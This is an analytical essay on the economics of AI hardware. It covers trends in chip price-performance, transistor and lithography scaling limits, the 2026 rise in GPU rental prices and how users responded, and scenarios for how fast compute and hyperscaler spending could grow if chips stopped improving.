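Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips improved by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers paid in 2025 dollars, and then fitted a trend to the results.

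It did not improve steadily, as averages worked out from Epoch's sales and price figures show:

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.33 | 79% |

Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, and was levelling off again by the last quarter of 2025. A flat year between generations is therefore poor evidence of a stall. The 49% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it rests on a single change of generation and the interval doesn't account for how typical that change was. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

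Epoch AI found slower growth over longer periods. In its dataset of 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on) released from 2006 to 2021, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 33% a year. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs that researchers used in machine learning and 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI's 2026 overview also reports a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

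Part of the gap comes from weighting. The older series counts every chip model equally, so a gaming card that no laboratory bought matters as much as a best-seller. The newer one weights chips by spending, so it also changes when buyers switch suppliers. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, while Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivered only 2.3 times. But Epoch prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia, which includes a large profit margin. If buyers switched to chips with lower margins, average performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress, but only until there was no margin left to cut.

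Number formats matter even more. The older series measures 32-bit arithmetic, so it misses most of the benefit of matrix units and shorter numbers. The newer one multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that handles numbers half as long at twice the speed scores the same. By that measure, a GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as a P100. Counting operations alone would raise the figure to about 150, because the GB300 is fastest with 4-bit numbers and the P100 with 16-bit ones. Which figure is more meaningful depends on how often 4-bit arithmetic is good enough.

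A doubling in computation per dollar every two to two and a half years seems the safest summary of the long-run trend. All these figures use purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets. Renting the same chips became more expensive in 2026.

### How much smaller transistors can get

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node. Node names such as "2 nanometre" once described a real dimension, but they are now marketing labels, as *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains. Two other measurements are more informative. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers build circuits. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of the area a circuit needs.

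Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives imec's expectations for both. The last column below follows from them.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
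| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Density would grow 3.2-fold in 12 years, or double about every seven years. Moore's law would give a factor of 64.

Gate pitch stays at 42 nm for about five years. From around A7, imec expects manufacturers to stack the two kinds of transistor that make up a logic circuit instead of placing them side by side. Intel has found in experiments that stacking shrinks logic circuits by 30% to 50%, but it doesn't make each transistor smaller, and the extra layers take extra manufacturing steps. imec has already pushed back its expected date for the 2-angstrom (0.2 nm) node from 2036 to around 2041.

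TSMC's plans for the next few years look similar. It expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to fit over 20% more logic into the same area than N2, which entered production in 2025, and to run up to 15% faster at the same power. A13, due in 2029, should save another 6% of area. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), A16, a new process for AI chips, has slipped to 2027 and offers only 7% to 10% more density than the preceding version of N2.

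The size of atoms sets the final limit on shrinking transistors. The pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats about every half nanometre, and a transistor can't be smaller than that. Electrons start tunnelling through a transistor well before it gets that small. Current chips are still far from the atomic limit, since the 48 by 132 nm unit at N2 spans about 90 by 240 repeats of the crystal. The gate, its electrical contacts and the insulation between them fill that space, and all of them have to keep working as they shrink.

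### Epoch's plateau and Veedrac's reply

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, turns the atomic limit into a date. It first fits the speed of 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 to the number of processing cores and the process size, meaning the node name in nanometres:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

The formula predicts about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the H100, which came out after the period the data covers. The actual figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 6.7 × 10¹³, so the prediction is fairly close.

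The model then extrapolates both features until they reach limits. Epoch ran it 1,000 times with different limits. Process size can't fall below 0.7 nm, and in most runs it stops between 0.7 and 3 nm. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, down to about 600,000, which is roughly the lowest number in past chips. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and performance stops rising around 2033. Performance plateaus between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

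The model leaves out matrix units and three-dimensional stacking, so its plateau is much less relevant to AI. An H100's matrix units already perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which is above the model's ceiling for 32-bit arithmetic. The model also uses process size, which is no longer a good guide to real transistor dimensions. Epoch found that the two tracked each other closely in the past, but imec's A7, A5 and A3 are nominally 0.7 nm, 0.5 nm and 0.3 nm, with gates about 40 nm apart. Manufacturers will therefore pass the model's "hard boundary" without any physical dimension coming near it.

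Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on hardware, argued in 2021 that chips had far more room to improve than commonly quoted limits suggest. According to Epoch, Veedrac thought transistor density could rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a self-critical review of that argument, Veedrac noted that TSMC's 3 nm generation had made the densest chips only about 35% denser. An industry roadmap had pushed back its date for wires with a half-pitch of 8 nm (half the distance from one wire to the next) from 2028 to 2033. Little had been heard since about most of the new memory technologies that looked promising in 2021, and Veedrac admitted giving too little weight to how often new nanotechnologies fail.

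Veedrac still thinks the physical argument holds. The review suggests that some of the delays happened because chipmakers found easier ways to save space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, and so put off the harder work of shrinking wires. Forecasters have also predicted the end of transistor shrinking too early. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported that a 2015 industry roadmap predicted shrinking transistors would stop being economical by 2021.

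Veedrac seems right that physics leaves room for further progress, but that room won't make computation cheaper if manufacturers can't use it at a reasonable cost. Epoch seems closer to right on timing. Its median date for the end of transistor shrinking is 2030, about when imec expects gate pitch to stop shrinking, although at a size far above Epoch's limit.

### The cost of printing smaller features

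Manufacturers print circuits by projecting light through optics onto a silicon wafer. The smallest feature they can print is roughly

0.32 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML is improving resolution by raising the NA, which requires larger and more precise mirrors. Most of the figures below are from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. The resolution of Hyper-NA follows from the formula.

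| Type of machine | NA | Smallest feature | Price | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA | 0.33 | 13 nm | about $180 million | 220 |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 8 nm | about $380 million | 175 |
| Hyper-NA (2030s, if at all) | 0.75 | about 6 nm | about $720 million (estimate) | – |

Instead of buying a better machine, a chipmaker can print one layer in several exposures on an old one. A low-NA machine costs about $0.8 million for each wafer it can process per hour, and a high-NA machine costs about $2.2 million. On machine prices alone, a high-NA exposure has to replace more than two and a half low-NA exposures to be worthwhile. Each extra exposure also needs masks and etching steps, so the true break-even point is lower. Storms (2025), in a talk abstract for an industry conference, put the saving from high-NA at 20% to 35% on the most demanding layers. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks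 that two low-NA exposures may still be cheaper.

Chipmakers have reached different conclusions about high-NA EUV machines. Intel has shipped the first high-volume logic product made with them, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*. In April 2026 a TSMC executive called the machines "very, very expensive" and praised the company's engineers for managing without them. By September TSMC intended to use them in volume from 2030, as ASML (2026) announced. Ten machines were then running at four customers. In *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, Huang (2026) expected further adoption to depend on whether chipmakers could justify the cost.

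With today's masks, high-NA optics expose only half the usual area. This matters for AI chips in particular, because a manufacturer has to stitch a very large chip together from two exposures. ASML and TSMC want to fix this with masks twice as wide, but these won't be ready for production until 2033.

Some lithography costs are falling. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, and *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that output could eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour. If machine prices stayed the same, the machine cost per wafer would roughly halve. But ASML may keep some of the benefit. *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) describes planned price increases that could cost TSMC billions. Whole factories have also become more expensive. Brooks put the cost of one at about $7 billion,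 and by 2021 the most advanced cost up to $20 billion.

### When denser chips stop being cheaper

The cost of a transistor is the price of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If A14 fits 20% more transistors into the same area as N2, each one becomes cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises by less than 20%. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so outsiders can't be certain whether A14 transistors will be cheaper.

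*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise prices on advanced nodes by 5% to 10% in 2027, plus 10% to 15% for customers who want more high-performance chips than they first ordered. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported a possible rise of up to 20%. A 20% increase would cancel the whole gain in density from N2 to A14. But it would be weak evidence about physical limits, because TSMC has few competitors and more orders than it can fill.

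More expensive wafers also add little to the price of an AI chip. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer. At $20,000 per wafer, roughly the price of an advanced one in the early 2020s, the silicon for each H100 cost a little over $300, or about 1% of the roughly $28,000 Nvidia charged. A 20% increase in the wafer price would add less than $70 per chip. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin make up much more of the price, so AI computation could keep getting cheaper for some time after transistors stopped doing so.

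### Memory

Memory is a more immediate problem, because the fast memory beside the processor is the most expensive component of an AI chip. It consists of stacked DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so engineers who shrink its footprint have to make it taller, and the tallest capacitors are becoming extremely thin for their height. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* estimates that DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade. Progress has also slowed for the faster SRAM inside the processor. Its cells did not shrink between TSMC's 5 nm process and the main version of its 3 nm process, and the 2 nm generation improves them by slightly under 20%.

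Memory can be too slow to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes per second from its main memory, so it must do about 300 operations per byte read to run at full speed. A chatbot writing an answer for one user does about one operation per byte, because it reads each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. Serving many users together lets the chip reuse each weight, but it also has to store and read data for each conversation. FLOP/s per dollar could therefore keep rising while the cost of running some models hardly fell.

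One plausible solution is to build DRAM cells in three dimensions, as memory makers plan to do. Veedrac now considers this a more likely solution than any exotic alternative. Another plausible solution is to put memory in the silicon layer that connects the chips in a package, which Imec expects to do. The density of that memory would rise from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by about 2041, doubling roughly every five years.

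### How much improvement is left

A rough calculation shows how these limits could combine. Suppose transistor density follows imec's roadmap and rises 3.2-fold by 2038. Suppose also that number formats halve in size once more, which doubles speed, and that competition raises Nvidia's price-performance about 2.5-fold, to the level Google's in-house chips had reached in late 2025. Computation per dollar would then rise 16-fold in 12 years, doubling every three years. The long-run trend would give a 28- to 64-fold rise.

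By then the gains from shorter numbers and lower margins would be gone. If nothing replaced them and density kept growing at the same rate, price-performance would double only every seven years. That figure depends on two optimistic assumptions, that silicon costs no more per square millimetre and that memory keeps up. It also leaves out faster transistors and new chip designs, so it could be too pessimistic. Matrix units, for example, gave an eightfold gain that few people would have counted on in 2016.

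## What happened when renting AI chips became dearer in 2026?

In a stall, a dollar would keep buying about as much computation as before. In 2026 it bought less for many customers, because the same chip cost more to rent than the year before. Most AI companies rent at least some of their chips by the hour, so their reactions give some idea of what people do when computation stops getting cheaper. This is only a partial test, because the chips on sale kept improving, manufacturers kept making more of them, and rents were falling again by late November.

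### How rents moved

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives the clearest record of the early months. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar bought 28% less computation. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. Advertised prices are less reliable because companies rent most chips on privately negotiated contracts, and advertised prices can stay the same for months while the chips sell out.

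Some customers renewed their H100 rentals at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. People in the business had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which compute much more cheaply, reached the market. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory), half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

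Rents rose again in the autumn and then fell. Parekh (2026) collected reports of the changes in *AI*, a newsletter post from 30 November. Ornn, which publishes an index of actual rental deals, reported that rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October. Since early November, rents had fallen 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200, another Blackwell chip. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. If both B200 figures come from the same index, B200 rents had risen by more than 60% in little more than two months before falling.

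SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic, Google and others, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Its largest customers were already paying about that much, so the shortage had cost small customers the most. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

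The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* thought that some startups had rented too much and were quietly trying to pass on the excess. According to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), one of these startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month, so it was unlikely to be selling because it was desperate for money.

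These figures don't form a single series. The $6.53 for an H200 in November and the $2.35 for an H100 in March are for different chips, come from different sources, and may be for different contract lengths. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that GPU rents rose in November, which could be true of the monthly average because B200 and H200 rents didn't peak until early that month.

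### Agents and memory

Much of the new demand came from AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model has to read the agent's earlier work, so the input keeps growing. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites usage data in which agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

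AI chips can write much less text when their inputs are long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could write if they all ran one large open model. They could write about 20 billion tokens per second if they read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 written, but only 500 million if they read 128,000. Making the input 16 times as long cut the output by a factor of about 40.

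Epoch estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold, and it predicted a shortage if this continued. The demand figure is rough because it uses token counts that mix large and small models. Some users' demand was growing much faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measured use by the company's researchers, which would grow about 4,000-fold in a year if it kept doubling monthly.

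SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents did little to reduce demand because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. The firm helps arrange chip rentals and uses coding agents enthusiastically, so I would treat that ratio as an impression.

The other cause was a shortage of memory chips. AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as the fast memory beside the processor. By early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return, which tightened the rental market further. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) notes that memory was also limiting how many AI chips manufacturers could make.

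Rents turned without any breakthrough in chips. Parekh points to new American rules that stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which should leave more chips for everyone else. Chip owners could also expect much more supply. JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and SpaceX had good reason to find renters before those chips arrived.

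### Why this was not a stall

An H100 rented out all year would bring in about $14,900 at the October 2025 price and $20,600 at the March 2026 price. The chip did the same amount of work per hour in both months, but its owner could charge the extra $5,700 because chips were scarce.

Meanwhile, new hardware kept improving. Blackwell chips still offered more than twice as many operations per dollar of purchase price as the H100, and their successor, Vera Rubin, was on its way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

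So rents rose while price-performance improved and the compute stock grew quickly. In a stall, an old chip might cost no more to rent than before, but next year's chip would be hardly any better. The remedies also differ. High rents encourage companies to build more capacity, which eventually brings rents down. In a stall, more factories would still help by increasing the compute stock, but they would not make transistors smaller.

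The cause of the higher rents makes no difference to a startup that has to pay the bill this month, but it matters a great deal for longer plans. A company that expects rents to fall next year can pay up or wait, while one that expects computation to stay expensive has a reason to redesign what it does.

### How users responded

Renters first tried to keep the chips they had. AI laboratories renewed their rentals of old H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers signed contracts for four years or more and paid over 20% in advance. Others divided their clusters and sublet the parts. All of this redistributed computing capacity without adding any. It was also part of the reason startups had a surplus to resell in November.

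Employers and software companies could also ration use or choose cheaper models. Epoch mentions reports that Apple set a generous limit of $300 worth of tokens a day for some of its engineers. AI.cc, which sells access to many models, reported that customers often sent each task to the cheapest model that could handle it. Its median business customer using this method paid 71% less than with a single supplier, according to Claw Times. That is a seller's claim about its own product, but the method is plausible because many requests don't need the best model.

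The prices users paid for tokens fell even while rents were high. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48%. A company that paid the market rent would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to earn as much per dollar of rent. Anthropic may not have achieved that, since it had older contracts and could accept a lower margin.

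The wider market moved the same way. EconoTimes reports that paid token use rose 79% from October to November, while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%. It attributes the fall to price competition. But an average weighted by volume also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes.

### Getting more from the same chips

Serving many users together lets a chip reuse each weight it reads from memory, and Epoch's model of token production shows how much this can achieve. In a well-run rack of 72 Blackwell chips, reading and arithmetic go on at the same time, because the system processes the next users' questions while it writes answers for the current ones. The time for a batch is then whichever is longer:

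- arithmetic: 1.5 milliseconds per user
- reading memory: 869 milliseconds, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user

These numbers assume that each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. They give the following results:

| Users served together | Arithmetic (ms) | Reading memory (ms) | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 874 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
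| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 |

With 100 users, the arithmetic circuits are idle more than four fifths of the time. Increasing the number of users to 869 raises output sixfold on the same hardware. Beyond that point, arithmetic capacity is the limit, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. Real systems produce less than this calculation predicts. Epoch estimated output at about 400,000 tokens per second after adjusting its model to match benchmark results and including a technique in which a small language model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

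Caching especially reduces computation for agents, because an agent's input at each step mostly repeats the text from the step before. The system can keep its earlier calculations and process only the new text. These stored calculations take up a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis describes how operators move them from the fast memory beside the processor to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, which is worthwhile only if done efficiently. DRAM was also expensive that year, which made it less clear how much money caching saved.

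Nvidia also improved its own software. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reports a fourfold gain in performance per watt from software alone on the GB200, an existing Blackwell system. We can't credit all of this gain to high rents, because Nvidia has good reason to tune its software anyway.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

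Total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The second figure combines chip sales data with an index of how well each chip runs trained models. The index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as FLOP/s.

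An invented example shows how the two figures can differ. Suppose the world has 100 old chips, each of which can run one agent. Over the next year it adds 80 new chips that do arithmetic twice as fast but can each run 4.5 agents, because they also have better memory and connections. Total arithmetic rises from 100 units to 260, and the number of agents the chips can run rises from 100 to 460.

Differences between real chips can be much larger. In a benchmark reported by Wccftech, each GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and each H200 only 1.4, although the GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Koparkar, writing for Nvidia, puts Vera Rubin at up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on agent work, but that is a maximum and Nvidia measured it itself. Li's figure of 4.6 is more informative about the world as a whole because it also counts older chips.

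Counting only FLOP/s would therefore have underestimated the computation available for agents. Even so, 4.6-fold growth is well below Epoch's figure of roughly tenfold growth in demand, which is consistent with rising rents. The growth beyond that in FLOP/s seems to have come mainly from buying better chips, so it might not recur in a real stall, when memory and connections might stop improving along with arithmetic.

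### Did anyone go back to rules?

None of these accounts describes a company that found computation too expensive and replaced a learned model with hand-written rules or a specialised system built on expert knowledge. In May, Epoch forecast that ordinary users would move to smaller models and that AI companies would serve models more efficiently. Both changes would reduce spending while keeping a general method. People can write rules for choosing which model to use for each task, but the models still perform the tasks.

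This is fairly weak evidence. Reporters were following chip rental prices and orders, and a firm that went back to a script for routine customer questions would be unlikely to make the news. The episode was also short. An expert system like Digital's R1 took years to build and hand over, so a company that expected more chips in 2027 had little reason to start one in 2026, whereas it could switch to a smaller model in an afternoon.

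Smaller models were also an unusually good alternative. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Hand-written rules therefore had to compete with learned models that were getting cheaper. The rules would have a better chance in a shortage that lasted many years, especially if smaller models stopped improving.

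## How fast could computation grow if chips stopped improving?

The world's supply of computation grew quickly throughout the rise in rents in 2026, which lasted about a year. If chips stopped improving for good, the supply could still grow, but more slowly. Better chips account for less than a third of recent growth. Companies got the rest by buying more chips and running each training job for longer, and they could keep doing both for a while. The pace would then depend mainly on how much they could spend.

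### Sources of past growth

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Epoch AI took the ten largest models at each point in time and fitted separate trends to the speed of the chips, the number of chips and the length of the run. The total growth is the product of the growth in these three factors, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the logarithm of the total.

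| Source of growth | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 × | 0.34 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 × | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 × | 0.43 | 33% |

The three trends multiply to 3.65, less than 4.2, because Epoch lacked some of the figures for some models. Among models with all three figures, the combined growth was 4.27-fold a year. The shares also depend on which models Epoch counts. If it counted only the five largest, the number of chips would account for 48% of the growth.

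A stall in price-performance would not simply remove the 27%, because manufacturers can also make a chip faster by making it larger and charging more for it. The H100, for example, is a hundred times as fast as the P100 but only 17 times as fast per dollar. We need to know what the hardware cost to work out how much a stall would remove.

### The same money without better chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated the hardware costs of 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold after inflation, so performance per dollar grew about 1.32-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so the cost per chip rose by roughly a fifth every year.

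Over five years, these rates compound to very different totals:

- with better chips: 2.5⁵ = 98
- with the same spending but no better chips: 1.9⁵ = 25

The company would have 25 times as much computation as at the start, instead of the 100 times it expected. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 70% of the expected growth and price-performance for 30%.

The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. A system 25 times as large, built from the same chips, would have 5 million chips, cost about $173 billion and need 7.4 gigawatts. On the old trend, the same money would have bought about 2 million much faster chips, which together would do four times as much computation as those 5 million. They would also use more electricity, about 9.6 gigawatts, because power needs were doubling every year on that trend.

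More recent figures give a similar split. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, capacity would double ten times in 70 months and power seven times, so about 70% of the growth came from bigger sites and 30% from more computation per watt. Power is only a rough stand-in for money, but the agreement is reassuring because Pilz and colleagues had data on only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers.

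### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Longer training runs contributed a third of past growth without requiring better chips, but there is a limit to how long a run is worth making. A laboratory that wants the best model by a certain date can start now, or it can wait and do a shorter run with better methods and cheaper chips. Each week of waiting loses a week of computing but makes the remaining weeks more productive. The two effects balance when the run's length in years equals 1 divided by the yearly rate of improvement, measured as a logarithm.

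Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year and growth in price-performance at 1.35-fold. These figures give

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's central estimate for the longest worthwhile run. Its range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, runs reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch's range for that date extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

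A stall would relax this limit slightly, because nobody would gain by waiting for cheaper chips. Without the 0.30, the best length for a training run is 10.9 months. That is about a quarter longer, which is less than one year's growth in training time at the recent pace, and the increase could happen only once. To keep training compute growing after that, laboratories would need more chips, either in larger clusters or in several clusters working on the same model.

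### Four scenarios

The scenarios below cover the compute stock, not just the chips used for the largest training run, because laboratories also need chips for experiments and everyone needs them to run finished models. They start from the recent pace, at which the capacity of newly added chips grew about 2.5-fold a year. They also assume that chips last six years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google gives this as the useful life of its servers and networking equipment.

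In the first scenario, price-performance rises 10% a year, about what imec's roadmap for transistor density would give by itself, and spending rises 20% a year. In the second, spending grows at the same rate but chips don't improve. In the third, spending is flat as well. In the fourth, chip purchases fall by 90% and stay at that level, as they might if a war cut off Taiwan's factories.

| Scenario | Price-performance | Spending | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years |
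|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stall (for comparison) | +35% a year | +20% a year | 17 × | 185 × |
| Slower improvement, rising spending | +10% a year | +20% a year | 8 × | 32 × |
| No improvement, rising spending | none | +20% a year | 6 × | 15 × |
| No improvement, flat spending | none | flat | 3.6 × | 3.6 × |
| Shrinking stock | none | −90%, then flat | 0.9 × | 0.4 × |

In the third scenario, if companies add one unit of capacity this year, they added 0.4 units last year, 0.16 the year before, and so on, for a total of 1.66 units over six years. Five years later, the stock is six units, one from each year's purchases, which is 3.6 times as much. Growth then stops because each new chip replaces one just like it.

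Most of the growth in the first five years is already under way, because the chips that wear out in those years are the relatively few that companies bought in the early 2020s. Even if companies cut purchases by 90%, the stock would stay above its present level for four years and collapse only when this year's chips wore out. The stock would settle below today's level only if purchases fell by more than 72%.

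After the first five years, spending matters much more. If it keeps rising 20% a year, the stock grows another 2.5-fold in the next five years, even with no improvement in chips. That would still be a drastic slowdown, because at the recent pace the stock grows that much in one year.

### How long spending could rise

Growth of 20% a year is modest by recent standards but would be hard to sustain. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at $777 billion in 2026. Growing 20% a year, that spending would reach $1.9 trillion in 2031 and $4.8 trillion in 2036.

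These companies used to pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter.

That is roughly what happened. In the third quarter, Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $33.5 billion, Alphabet's by $9.1 billion and Meta's by $2.1 billion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left, so the four together were about $26 billion short. That shortfall includes a $5.2 billion fine Alphabet paid to the European Union, which was unrelated to building data centres. But by Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' free cash flow (what remains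 after capital spending) over the preceding twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier.

A company can run short of cash in this way while making a profit, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. All five companies in Epoch's comparison were profitable. But a company that is short of cash can increase its spending faster than its cash flow only if somebody else provides the money. If cash flow kept growing 23% a year, the companies could raise spending by about 20% a year, as in the scenarios, without borrowing ever larger sums, but they couldn't keep raising it by 70% a year.

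For now, investors are providing the money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt behind one expansion by Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. For most of this debt, investors lend to a separate company, which buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment to recover money, and Broadcom, which benefits from TPU sales, covers most of any remaining shortfall.

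Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest portion of the debt, which had Broadcom's support, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without it. On a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments over five years, the higher rate adds only about 8% to each payment. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, which seems right for the next year or two.

Over a longer period, borrowing on this scale is riskier. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, over twice as much as in 2025. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank also put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. The Bank thought that so much borrowing might be pushing up interest rates around the world, and warned that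 the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

If chips stopped improving, used chips would be safer collateral for lenders, because they would keep more of their value with no better ones to replace them. But lenders also rely on AI companies earning much more in future, and a stall might make them doubt that. The second effect is probably larger, since loans are repaid from revenue and the collateral matters only if borrowers stop paying.

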